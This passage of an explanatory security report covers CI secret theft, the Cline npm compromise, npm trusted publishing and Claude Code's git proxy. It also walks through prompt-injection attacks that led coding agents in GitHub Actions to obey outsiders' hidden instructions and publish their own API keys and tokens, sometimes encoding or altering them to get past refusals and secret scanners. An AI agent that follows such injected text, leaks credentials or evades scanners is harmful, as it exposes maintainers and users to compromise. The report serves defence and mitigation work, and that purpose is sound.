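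The number of secrets one job can expose depends on the project. In an earlier campaign, also called GhostAction, GitGuardian counted 3,325 secrets stolen from 817 repositories, or about four per repository. The wfx-loot script took more kinds of material, including source code, cloud settings, command histories, and tokens for AI tools such as Cursor and Copilot.

Cloud accounts may be exposed even if the project stores no cloud password. Many projects have replaced stored passwords with OIDC federation. GitHub gives the running job a short-lived, signed statement of which repository it belongs to. The cloud provider checks the signature and opens a temporary session if the account's owner has chosen to trust that repository. This is safer than a stored password because there is no permanent key to steal. But the provider can't tell whether the repository's owner or a thief wrote the job's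 instructions, so malicious code inside the job gets a session too.

Sometimes an attacker who can push code doesn't need to steal secrets, because the company's systems automatically run what its developers push. 1Password, which makes a password manager, disclosed such a case in November 2026. According to Network Security Magazine's *1Password Discloses Breach* (2026), an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account, pushed malicious code to the company's backend services and used it to download customers' names, email addresses and some account-recovery tokens. The company says the attacker did not reach any customer vaults. It has not said how the attacker took over the account.

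### Why changing every token may not be enough

The wfx-loot script also tried to change the cloud account's rules about whom to trust. Rotation, which replaces stolen secrets, would not reverse such a change because those rules contain no secret.

On Amazon's cloud, the script rewrites the trust policy of a role, which is a set of permissions that approved users or programs can take on. Any Amazon cloud account can then take on the role, so the attacker can return from their own account without using any of the victim's credentials. On Microsoft's Azure, the script adds a federated identity credential, a rule that lets workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a password. This access is somewhat weaker, since the attacker presumably still needs a way to run a workflow there, though a second stolen account with write access would be enough.

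The script also creates new long-lived Amazon keys. Owners who rotate only the keys they know about will leave these active. Help Net Security therefore advises victims to check every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach and remove each change by hand.

This clean-up is easy to leave unfinished. In more than 100 repositories, the attacker inserted the wfx-loot script into workflow files that the GhostAction attacker had left there a month earlier. When Aikido counted the probe pull requests, 92% were still open, so most owners had probably not noticed them.

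### What a sandbox would have changed

If a developer had let an agent install Nx on 26 August 2025 in a sandbox without the developer's home directory and tokens, the install script would still have run, but it would have found no GitHub or npm token, SSH keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It also could not have uploaded anything, because the upload depended on the developer's GitHub login. The attacker would have had no token from that machine to use in the second wave. The sandbox would have prevented most of the damage to the individual developer.

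Some secrets could still have been exposed. Those in the project folder, such as passwords in a .env file, have to be in the sandbox if the tests use them, and the agent's own model key is often there too. A different attacker could also have used an upload method that doesn't require the victim's login. A network limit would block the two private servers that wfx-loot used but would probably allow GitHub, where the Nx script sent its data.

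A sandbox around the agent also doesn't restrict programs that run outside it. Wiz found that the Nx malware often ran through the Nx extension for the VS Code editor, and attackers also compromised the GitHub employee's machine through an editor extension. To stop those infections, the developers would have had to sandbox the editor and its extensions as well.

The other thefts happened on computers that a developer's sandbox doesn't cover. The attacker took Nx's npm token from a CI job. The Fly.io tokens came from a connection between two online services, although it isn't clear where the attacker copied them. Any stolen push token that still works exposes the CI secrets and cloud accounts in the same way, no matter how carefully the developer isolates the agent.

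If prompt injection takes control of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to push, the agent can add malicious code to a workflow without ever seeing a token. Repository owners can reduce this risk by refusing changes to workflow files and, with a control that GitHub (2026) introduced in June, by limiting who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. Blocking changes to workflow files is not enough by itself, because workflows run other files in the repository. In one Nextcloud repository, the wfx-loot attacker left the workflow alone and added the credential-stealing code to an update script that the workflow already ran.

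## Agents in GitHub Actions that posted their own keys

In the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker needed push access to reach the secrets in a project's CI jobs. If a job runs a coding agent, someone without push access may be able to reach the job's secrets by opening an issue or a pull request. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub would publish their own credentials on GitHub after reading text written by an outsider.

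### How an agent runs inside a job

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow file sets which events start a job, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request. Each job runs on a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub discards afterwards. A job that runs an agent typically downloads the repository, builds a prompt from the maintainer's instructions and the event's text, and starts the agent with tools such as a shell, a file reader and access to GitHub's API. Projects use these jobs to review pull requests and sort bug reports. For *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

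In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can write much of what the agent reads. This includes issue titles, descriptions and comments, as well as the branch names, commit messages and changed files in a pull request.

Some actions limit who can start the agent. According to GMO Flatt Security, Claude Code Action by default responds only to users with write access to the repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found such checks in only 21 of the 1,033 published actions (reusable workflow steps) it examined. This somewhat overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and only 160 ran an agent with tools. But even if all 21 are among those 160, about 87% of the agents have no such check.

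A maintainer's approval can also fail to stop an attack. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026) describes attackers hiding instructions in parts of a comment that GitHub does not display, or editing harmless text after a maintainer starts the agent but before the agent reads it.

The job needs a model API key, which the maintainer saves in the repository's settings. It also gets a GITHUB_TOKEN, a bearer token that GitHub creates for each job. This token works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. The workflow file can limit its permissions, for example by allowing it to write comments but not push code. By default, the standard checkout step stores the token in the downloaded repository's git settings, where any agent with read access to those files can find it.

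Claude Code Action normally uses a token that belongs to Anthropic's GitHub app instead of the GITHUB_TOKEN, so a maintainer who restricts the permissions of only the GITHUB_TOKEN presumably leaves the agent's access to GitHub unchanged. The job may also hold cloud logins or publishing tokens, depending on the project.

By default, GitHub withholds saved secrets from pull requests from outsiders' forks, but not from workflows that start from an issue or a comment. Maintainers can also give up this protection by using the `pull_request_target` trigger. Those who want an agent to review outsiders' pull requests automatically have a good reason to use it, because the agent needs its API key to run.

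The agent's results usually go where outsiders can read them, in comments, pull requests and commits. In a public repository, the job's log is public too.

### What Guan and his colleagues demonstrated

Guan described three attacks in a post of 15 April 2026, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. He found the problem in Anthropic's tool, then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name Comment and Control plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct malware. These attacks need no such server because GitHub carries both the instruction and the stolen secret.

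| Tool | Text that carried the instruction | Secrets exposed | Way out through GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | Pull request comment and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Public issue comment |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue's description | GITHUB_TOKEN, Copilot API token, GitHub personal access token, a one-time job value | File committed to a pull request |

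Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, put the pull request's title directly into its prompt. The action ran Claude with unrestricted tools and gave it all the job's environment variables. Claude followed an instruction in the title and included the credentials in its report as a "security finding", which the action posted. Because of GitHub's rule on forks, an outsider can use this attack only in a repository that gives secrets to outsiders' pull requests.

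Google's action had more protection. Fendley and colleagues found that its prompt labelled the user's text as untrusted and that the agent could run only a short list of commands, though one of them could display files. The agent program removed the API key from the environment of the commands it started but kept the key in its own, and Linux lets a process read the environment of another process running under the same account.

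Copilot had a similar weakness. A maintainer assigned it an issue that looked like an ordinary request but contained instructions in a hidden comment. GitHub had removed sensitive variables from Copilot's shell, but the shell could still read them from the environments of the main program and a connector. Copilot then wrote the results to a file in encoded form, which hid the tokens' recognizable prefixes from GitHub's secret scanner.

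A thief who copies the GITHUB_TOKEN from a comment may have only minutes to use it, but the model API key works until someone revokes it. The personal access token could be more useful to the thief than either, depending on its permissions and lifetime.

### Why the network allowlist did not help

Copilot also had a firewall that allowed connections only to listed addresses. The list included github.com because Copilot has to fetch code from GitHub and push its changes there. The firewall therefore allowed Copilot to push the file with the credentials to a pull request, and the attacker downloaded it from there.

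The firewall checks only where a connection goes, so it cannot distinguish a push that contains stolen tokens from a bug fix pushed to the same place. Limiting the agent to its own repository would not have helped either, because the attacker was waiting for the pull request there.

The list does restrict an attacker's options. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, blocking connections stopped attempts to send credentials to an outside server. An attacker who has to use GitHub leaves evidence in comments, commits or logs that a maintainer can find. But if the agent's job is to publish something, the network limit has to allow publishing, and any secret the agent can read may get out that way.

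### Demonstrations and known attacks

Guan's attacks were demonstrations, and OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported no known exploitation when SecurityWeek covered them in April. Fendley and colleagues tested in private copies of public projects, with synthetic secrets. But attackers have tried related methods. In June 2026 Microsoft reported prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one, an agent followed instructions in an issue and prepared a pull request that would have added malicious code to a documentation site. Microsoft believes the person behind it was testing in a copy of a well-known project. The worst known case is the Cline compromise of February 2026, which began with prompt injection through an issue and ended in the unauthorised release of an npm package.

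Fendley and colleagues identified 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568 from active repositories. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions and confirmed that 496 were exploitable. Both shares are 3.7%, but this is a coincidence. The larger collection appears to include workflows without an agent, so the share among its agent workflows must be much higher. It is probably higher than Wang and colleagues' share partly because Fendley and colleagues also count attacks that require a maintainer to start the agent.

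Such estimates depend on details that are easy to get wrong without running the workflow. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task in real GitHub jobs, and 14 succeeded. AgentDojo, a simulator that researchers use to test agents, predicted four of those successes and also predicted success for eight attacks that failed. The simulator had no copy of the token in the git settings, for example, so an agent that looked there found nothing. Another attack worked every time from the repository owner's account but failed from an outsider's, because GitHub never started the outsider's job.

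### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated Guan's finding critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It paid him $100 and said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It also added security advice to the documentation and blocked the command Guan had used to list other processes' variables. Guan replied that a different command could get the same information.

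Google paid $1,337, and Fendley and colleagues report that it fixed the flaw they found in its action. GitHub closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to keep these variables away from the shell. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". It said it was looking for ways to restrict the problem further.

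Kelly, citing The Register, notes that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Security tools often rely on CVEs to warn about outdated software, so a project that had pinned its workflow to an old version of one of these actions might never have received a warning.

### The file reader that Anthropic's sandbox did not cover

Microsoft's study shows why blocking one command is a weak fix. It examined Claude Code Action, a more general tool than the one Guan attacked first. If a maintainer allowed users without write access to start the action, Anthropic's safeguards already ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed credentials from their environment.

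Claude's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, outside the sandbox. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so the tool could read the Anthropic API key and any other credentials there. Microsoft's injected text also had Claude alter the key slightly before writing it down, which avoided a refusal by the model and kept GitHub's secret scanner from recognising the key. Depending on the workflow's settings, Claude could then expose the key through a web request, an issue comment or the job's log.

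Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. The test used a setting that Anthropic leaves off by default. On 5 May, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the file reader from opening some sensitive system files, including this one. The fix did not remove the key from the program's environment, so Anthropic still has to ensure that no other tool can read it there.

### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

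In August 2026, Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations, and that an outsider could start an attack by opening a single issue. Witts (2026) writes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole CI secrets from those repositories. If so, the attacks exposed real secrets rather than invented ones, although Meged was a researcher reporting a flaw.

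Witts attributes the attacks to "trust-handoff failures", meaning flaws in how the agents' code decides what to trust. In separate work, Isbarov and colleagues found one such flaw. Coding agents load files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md from a repository as instructions from its maintainers. If the job downloads a pull request before starting the agent, an outsider can add such a file to the pull request, and the agent will treat its contents as the maintainers' instructions.

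Where the attack arrived made a large difference in the tests. Six of nine models refused every attack on their credentials or judgement that arrived in a pull request description or an issue, but seven of the nine obeyed both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, did not. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and newer models may behave differently. The instruction-file attack also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

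### Configuration errors or a flawed design

Maintainers can prevent many of these thefts by changing their workflows. Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes against nine attacks, including four attempts to steal a credential, and checked whether the agent could still complete five legitimate reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Credential thefts that still worked (of 4) | All attacks that still worked (of 9) | Legitimate reviews completed (of 5) |
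|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout does not store the token | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All three changes above | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Not storing the token takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so it is worth doing in any job that does not need the stored token. An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%. Isbarov and colleagues also caution that restricting tools blocks the commands they tried but may not block every other route. In Microsoft's study, the file reader was a route that remained open.

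These results and the default settings that withhold secrets from forks and keep outsiders from starting Claude Code Action support the view that the leaks are configuration errors. Anthropic had also warned that its security reviewer was not hardened against prompt injection. A maintainer who gives one job text from strangers, shell access and valuable secrets has taken a risk that the documentation describes.

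But configuration does not explain the Copilot case, in which the maintainer only assigned an issue. It also explains little about Meged's attacks if the vendors were running their own defaults. And sometimes the safer setting would defeat the tool's purpose. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository that lets any user start an agent to label new issues. Restricting it to trusted authors would block the attacks, but it would also stop the agent from labeling the many bug reports that strangers write.

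The design is therefore the more basic problem, while configuration largely determines which projects are exposed to it. Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests and posts comments already takes untrusted input and communicates with the outside, so it should hold no secrets, yet it needs a model API key to run. Splitting reading and writing between separate jobs can keep the more powerful GitHub token away from the untrusted text, but the job that reads the text still needs the model key. As long as the action expects that key in the agent's environment, a maintainer cannot fully follow the rule. The action's developer could solve this by having a proxy outside the agent's reach add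 the key to each request to the model provider.

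## The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers were using another agent, Claude, to sort bug reports in their public repository, and the thief probably reached the token through that job. The bug-sorting job never held the token, because Cline kept its publishing credentials in a separate release job, but a shared store of files connected the two jobs.

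### How the triage job could change a release

Developers mostly use Cline through its VS Code extension, which has about five million installs, but it also has a command-line version on npm. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes the flaw he found in it. The workflow gave Claude a shell and switched off the default that limits Claude Code Action to users with write access. It also put the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so any GitHub user could try prompt injection through the title of a new issue.

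Cline had limited what a hijacked agent could reach directly. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, the triage job could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Its only valuable secret was the Anthropic API key. The publishing tokens belonged to the nightly release job, which built and published a test version of Cline.

The jobs shared GitHub's build cache. A CI job can save its folder of downloaded packages in the cache under a label, and later jobs that look for the same label get the folder back instead of downloading everything again. Cline's nightly job derived the label from the file that lists the project's exact dependencies. GitHub does not compare the folder's contents with that list, so a matching label does not guarantee that the folder contains the right packages. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises developers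 to treat restored files as untrusted input.

GitHub divides the cache by branch. At the time, any workflow running on the main branch could write to the part of the cache that other main-branch workflows read, even if its instructions didn't include caching. Both of Cline's jobs ran on the main branch. A job could not overwrite an existing entry, but it could replace one by making GitHub discard it and then saving a new entry under the same label.

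| Who or what | Could alter | Which was trusted by |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | The title of an issue | The triage agent |
| The triage agent | Files in the shared cache | The nightly release job |
| The nightly release job | The package it published | npm and two extension marketplaces |
| npm and the marketplaces | The version they offered for download | Developers who install or update Cline |

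An attacker who controlled the triage agent could therefore get the publishing tokens even though the agent didn't hold them. The agent only had to alter cached files that the release job would restore at about 2 am UTC. The release job would then run code from those files with its own permissions, and that code could read the tokens. Restricting the triage job's GitHub token did not prevent this, because writing to the cache did not depend on that token's permissions.

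The job for full releases was better protected, since it did not read from the cache and, according to Cline, a maintainer had to approve production releases. But the nightly job's tokens could also publish full releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, a second extension marketplace, issue tokens for a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline used one publisher for both nightly and full releases. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both kinds of release in the same package. Khan recommended separate packages and publishers for the nightly versions, so that a stolen nightly token could not publish anything else.

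### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He did not take Cline's tokens. He worked out the remaining steps from the workflow files and how GitHub's cache behaves. He had used the same cache technique successfully in earlier vulnerability reports to other projects.

He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach them again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

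By then someone else had probably been at work for almost two weeks. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. An account named to look like GitHub's automation had opened the issue with an injected instruction in the title, then closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from there. On 27 January, the same account had tried a different injection on a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software company. Bargury thinks the person was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards.

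Khan had separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache poisoning (planting altered files in a cache). On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline.

Bargury is highly confident that the account behind the issue stole the token and published the tampered version. The evidence for the attempt is strong, but no public record shows the token leaving the nightly job or identifies who used it on 17 February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of the theft. Bargury's date for the theft also seems too early. He gives the minute the issue opened, but the nightly job would not normally have run for another 22 hours. The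 token was most likely stolen through the cache in the days that followed, which fits the failures Khan saw.

### The tampered release and the token that stayed active

The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 am Pacific time. Its main program was identical to the previous release's, and the only additions were a new version number and an install script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and marked 2.3.0 as unsafe to use seven minutes later, so the tampered version was the current one for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, an aggregator's summary, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Automated systems also download npm packages, so fewer people were probably affected. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor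 extensions.

Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, rated the overall impact as low, while Bargury objected that the severity of such a breach is "as high as it gets". Plate was rating the damage the release did, which was small because of what the attacker chose to put in it. Bargury was rating what the breach made possible, since the attacker could have used the same token to publish a script that stole credentials from every machine that installed it, like the one in the Nx packages.

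Cline had meant to revoke this token eight days earlier, on 9 February, but someone deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials. The developers then checked npm's token page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 11 February, after Khan had forwarded the anonymous claim, Cline told him that it had revoked every previously issued token. It corrected this only after the unauthorised release.

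StepSecurity found that a user account called clinebotorg had published the release, so the token presumably belonged to that account and not to the organisation. That may explain why the page was misleading. Cline now tests the old credential directly to see whether it still works. This test is much better evidence than a list of tokens, and anyone who rotates credentials after a leak can run it.

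### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived, signed OIDC identity token, the same kind that CI jobs use to log in to cloud accounts. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. npm then accepts releases from jobs whose identity token names both, so copying the workflow to another repository doesn't help an attacker. npm also attaches provenance automatically if the package and its repository are public.

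Cline had used trusted publishing for some releases before the theft. StepSecurity's comparison shows that a trusted publisher released an earlier version, and Plate concludes that the attacker bypassed this process with a long-lived token. The attacker could do this because npm still accepts tokens after a package adopts trusted publishing, unless a maintainer turns them off. A project that sets up trusted publishing but keeps an old token therefore gets the convenience of trusted publishing but little of its protection.

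Cline may have kept the token because npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package until September 2026, and Cline published the same package from two workflows. GitHub acknowledged in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that this limit led some maintainers to keep a long-lived token for their other workflows. A package can now have up to ten configurations. After the incident, Cline said that it published to npm only through OIDC and had no long-lived npm tokens left.

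### npm's rules on tokens and approval

GitHub, which owns npm, has gradually reduced what a stored token can do. It stopped issuing "classic" tokens, the oldest and broadest kind, in November 2025. Bahmutov recalls in *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions* that npm revoked his publishing tokens at the end of that year, which broke his automatic releases.

Their replacements, granular tokens, have an expiry date and can be limited to particular packages. Some can skip two-factor authentication (2FA), the extra proof of identity that npm otherwise requires, because an automated job cannot enter a code. A thief could previously use one of these 2FA-skipping tokens to take over an account. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), they can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings.

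Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, in which the job uploads a package to a queue and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that this approval requirement also applies to trusted publishing if the maintainer limits the workflow to staging. A workflow cannot approve its own release, because npm does not accept OIDC tokens for approvals.

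As of November 2026, the rules are as follows.

| Means of publishing | What npm permits | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token | Nothing | None |
| Granular token that skips 2FA | Direct publishing, unless the package disallows tokens | From about January 2027, only staging and reading private packages |
| Trusted publisher created since 3 September 2026 | Staging; direct publishing only if a maintainer allows it | None announced |
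| Trusted publisher created before 20 May 2026 | Direct publishing, unless a maintainer has changed the setting | None announced |
| Maintainer with 2FA | Direct publishing and approval of staged packages | None announced |

For the strongest protection, npm recommends limiting trusted publishers to staging and disallowing tokens. Neither is required, and projects that set up trusted publishing early keep the more permissive setting until someone changes it.

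### What the remedy would have stopped

The release of 17 February depended on a token that still worked more than a week after Cline had fixed the original vulnerability. If Cline had used npm's trusted publishing for every release and disallowed tokens, the attacker would have had no working npm token, and deleting the wrong one would not have mattered. But trusted publishing on npm would not have protected the two marketplace tokens in the same nightly job, which could publish the extension. The extension has far more users than the command-line version.

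Trusted publishing would have helped much less while the attacker could still run code in the nightly job. Like a cloud provider, npm can't distinguish malicious code inside a trusted job from the project's own code, so code planted in the nightly job could request an identity token or alter the package before the job published it. The job would then be a confused deputy, publishing the attacker's package under a valid identity.

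Three months after the Cline release, an attacker compromised TanStack, a widely used collection of JavaScript libraries. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* records that on 11 May 2026 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, using the project's genuine trusted publishing arrangement. Nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The attacker started from a pull request, poisoned the cache that the release job used, and took the identity token from the running job's memory. The packages contained malware that stole credentials, including the GitHub login of the Nx developer whose account later led attackers to GitHub's own repositories.

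GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that the feature's credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but the TanStack attacker extracted one. Because these credentials are short-lived, a thief has only a brief period to use them, whereas the Cline thief could wait for weeks. Even so, the TanStack attacker poisoned 42 packages in six minutes.

A valid identity can also make a bad release harder to notice. Cline 2.3.0 looked suspicious because it came from a user account and lacked provenance. But a package from a poisoned release job can have provenance that correctly names the project's repository and workflow, even though some files used in the build were not genuine.

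| Protection | Thief with a stolen npm token | Attacker running code in the release job |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, tokens still accepted | Can publish | Can publish |
| Trusted publishing, tokens disallowed | Cannot publish | Can publish while the job runs |
| Staging only, tokens disallowed | Cannot publish | Needs a maintainer's approval |
| Release job does not use the cache | Can publish | Has to find another way into the job |

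Human approval is the only one of these protections that still applies once an attacker controls the release job. It would very likely have stopped version 2.3.0, because no maintainer expected a release at 3:26 a.m. An expected nightly version with one altered file would be harder to catch. npm scans staged packages for malware before anyone can approve them, but a script that installs a legitimate program such as OpenClaw might pass the scan. Frequent approvals also tend to become routine, as they did for the developers who saved passwords in Claude Code's approval file. Bahmutov, who maintains more than 400 packages, insists that their release process be automatic.

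GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 of npm's command-line program no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them. This change would probably have kept Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw, though malicious code in a package's main program would still run when the user started it.

The easiest fix is to stop the release job from restoring cached files that less trusted jobs can write. npm's example workflow turns caching off with the comment "never use caching in release builds", and Cline removed the cache from all jobs that handle publishing credentials. Builds take somewhat longer without the cache, but this hardly matters for a job that runs once a night.

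GitHub has since closed much of this gap. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), since June a workflow that an outsider can start on the main branch can read the shared cache but not write to it. Cline's triage job would fall under this rule, because anyone could start it by opening an issue. But the rule depends on who can start the job, not on whose text the agent reads. Scheduled jobs keep their write access, so an agent that sorts new issues every night could still alter the cache after reading a stranger's instructions.

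## The git proxy in Claude Code on the web

The Nx attacker could open thousands of private repositories because the malicious script had found GitHub logins on developers' machines. Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released on 20 October 2025, keeps the real GitHub credential on Anthropic's servers and gives the agent's virtual machine (VM) only a session credential. A proxy between the VM and GitHub checks each git request before it attaches the real credential. Anthropic has since loosened one of these checks, so the proxy no longer stops a session from pushing to a project's main branch.

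### Where the real credential goes

A developer starts a session by choosing a repository and describing a task. According to Anthropic, the service copies the repository to a new VM, where Claude edits files and runs tests. When Claude reaches a stopping point, it pushes a branch for the developer to review.

Anthropic said in its announcement that git credentials and signing keys are "never inside the sandbox with Claude Code". The VM instead holds what Anthropic calls a "short-lived credential scoped to that session". Anthropic does not specify how long this credential lasts.

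Developers can connect GitHub through the browser or the terminal. If they use the browser, a session can work in a private repository only if the owner has installed Anthropic's GitHub app and included that repository. If they use the terminal, Claude Code sends Anthropic the token saved by GitHub's command-line tool, the same kind of token that the Nx script collected. Sessions can then work in any repository the token can reach.

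The browser connection is therefore safer for someone whose account can access many private repositories. The terminal command also leaves the original token on the laptop, where malware can still steal it. Disconnecting GitHub deletes Anthropic's copy, but the token keeps working until the developer revokes it on GitHub.

Anthropic stores many users' tokens in one place, so a breach there could affect many users at once. Some of the tokens stolen in the wfx-loot campaign came from a similar connection between GitHub and a hosting company. Anthropic does encrypt the tokens, and a laptop that runs strangers' install scripts is probably an easier target.

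### One push, step by step

Git usually pushes over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Petrenko explains in *What Did the Agent Just Push?* that such a push takes two requests and is easy for a proxy to inspect. Suppose Claude has fixed a login bug and pushes the result to a branch called fix-login. The proxy's checks described below come from Anthropic's documentation, but their order is an assumption.

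1. Git contacts the proxy, presents the session credential, and asks which branches the repository has and which commit each one points to.
2. Git sends the new commits with a short list of changes. Each entry names a branch, the commit it pointed to before and the commit it should point to now.
3. The proxy checks that the session credential is valid and that the repository belongs to this session.
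4. The proxy reads the list of changes. It rejects the push if an entry would delete a branch or update anything other than a branch, such as a tag (a fixed label that often marks a release).
5. The proxy replaces the session credential with the real GitHub credential and forwards the request.
6. GitHub checks whether the account may write to the repository and whether the repository's own rules allow the change. It then updates fix-login, and the proxy passes the reply back to git.

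The real credential never enters the VM, so malicious code there can't find it in any file or environment variable. But that code could still ask the proxy to push a malicious commit, which the proxy can't distinguish from a bug fix. Anthropic's announcement therefore overstated the protection when it claimed that even if an attacker compromises the code in the sandbox, "the user is kept safe from further harm".

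Anthropic notes that GitHub can reject a push containing such a commit if the commit changes workflow files and the login from the terminal lacks a permission called the workflow scope. Anthropic explains how to add the permission, but developers who don't need it might prefer to leave it out, since the wfx-loot attacker usually reached a project's CI secrets by editing workflow files.

### A push to the main branch

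Most projects treat one branch, usually called main, as the official version of the code. Some deploy every change to main automatically, so a bad commit there can reach users before anyone reviews it.

If prompt injection led Claude to push to main instead of fix-login, the proxy as designed in October 2025 would have refused the push at step 4. Anthropic gave "ensuring it is only pushing to the configured branch" as an example of the proxy's checks. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described this limit in July 2026, with pushes working "only against the session's current working branch".

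By late November, Anthropic had changed the rule. Anthropic now says that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update" and refers users to branch protection rules and rulesets, GitHub's settings for who may change a branch and how. So the proxy forwards the push to main, and only GitHub can refuse it, at step 6.

| Request from the session | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
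| Push to the session's own branch | Proxy forwards it | Proxy forwards it |
| Push to main | Proxy refuses | Proxy forwards it, and GitHub's branch rules decide |
| Push of a tag | Proxy refuses | Proxy refuses |
| API request about a repository outside the session | Proxy refuses | Proxy refuses |

If main has no rule, GitHub accepts the push. If a rule requires a pull request, GitHub rejects the push unless the connected account is allowed to bypass the rule, as administrators' accounts often are. In that case, GitHub accepts the push and shows a notice that the push bypassed a rule. GitHub describes these notices as informational and "not designed to block workflows".

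Because the proxy attaches the developer's own credential, GitHub applies the same rules to Claude's pushes as to the developer's. A post for Karakun (2026) describes the problem this creates for developers who want to push small changes to main but don't want their agents to. A rule without exceptions blocks both, while an exception for the developer's account also covers the agent. The post recommends giving the agent a separate identity that can't bypass rules. In Claude Code on the web, this would presumably mean connecting a machine account instead of the developer's own.

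Anthropic may have dropped the old limit because some tasks need to update several branches. GitHub's branch rules also have the advantage of covering every push, including those from an agent on a laptop. But the old limit needed no setup, and it applied even if the developer's account could bypass GitHub's rules. For anyone who has never configured branch rules, the current design protects main less than the one Anthropic announced.

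Anthropic doesn't list force pushes among the pushes the proxy rejects, so a GitHub rule against them is also worth having. A force push replaces a branch's history, which can remove commits almost as effectively as deleting the branch.

### Requests to GitHub's API

An agent also needs to read issues, comment on pull requests and check test results. These actions go through GitHub's API, which normally requires a token. GitHub's command-line tool and many scripts look for this token in the `GH_TOKEN` environment variable.

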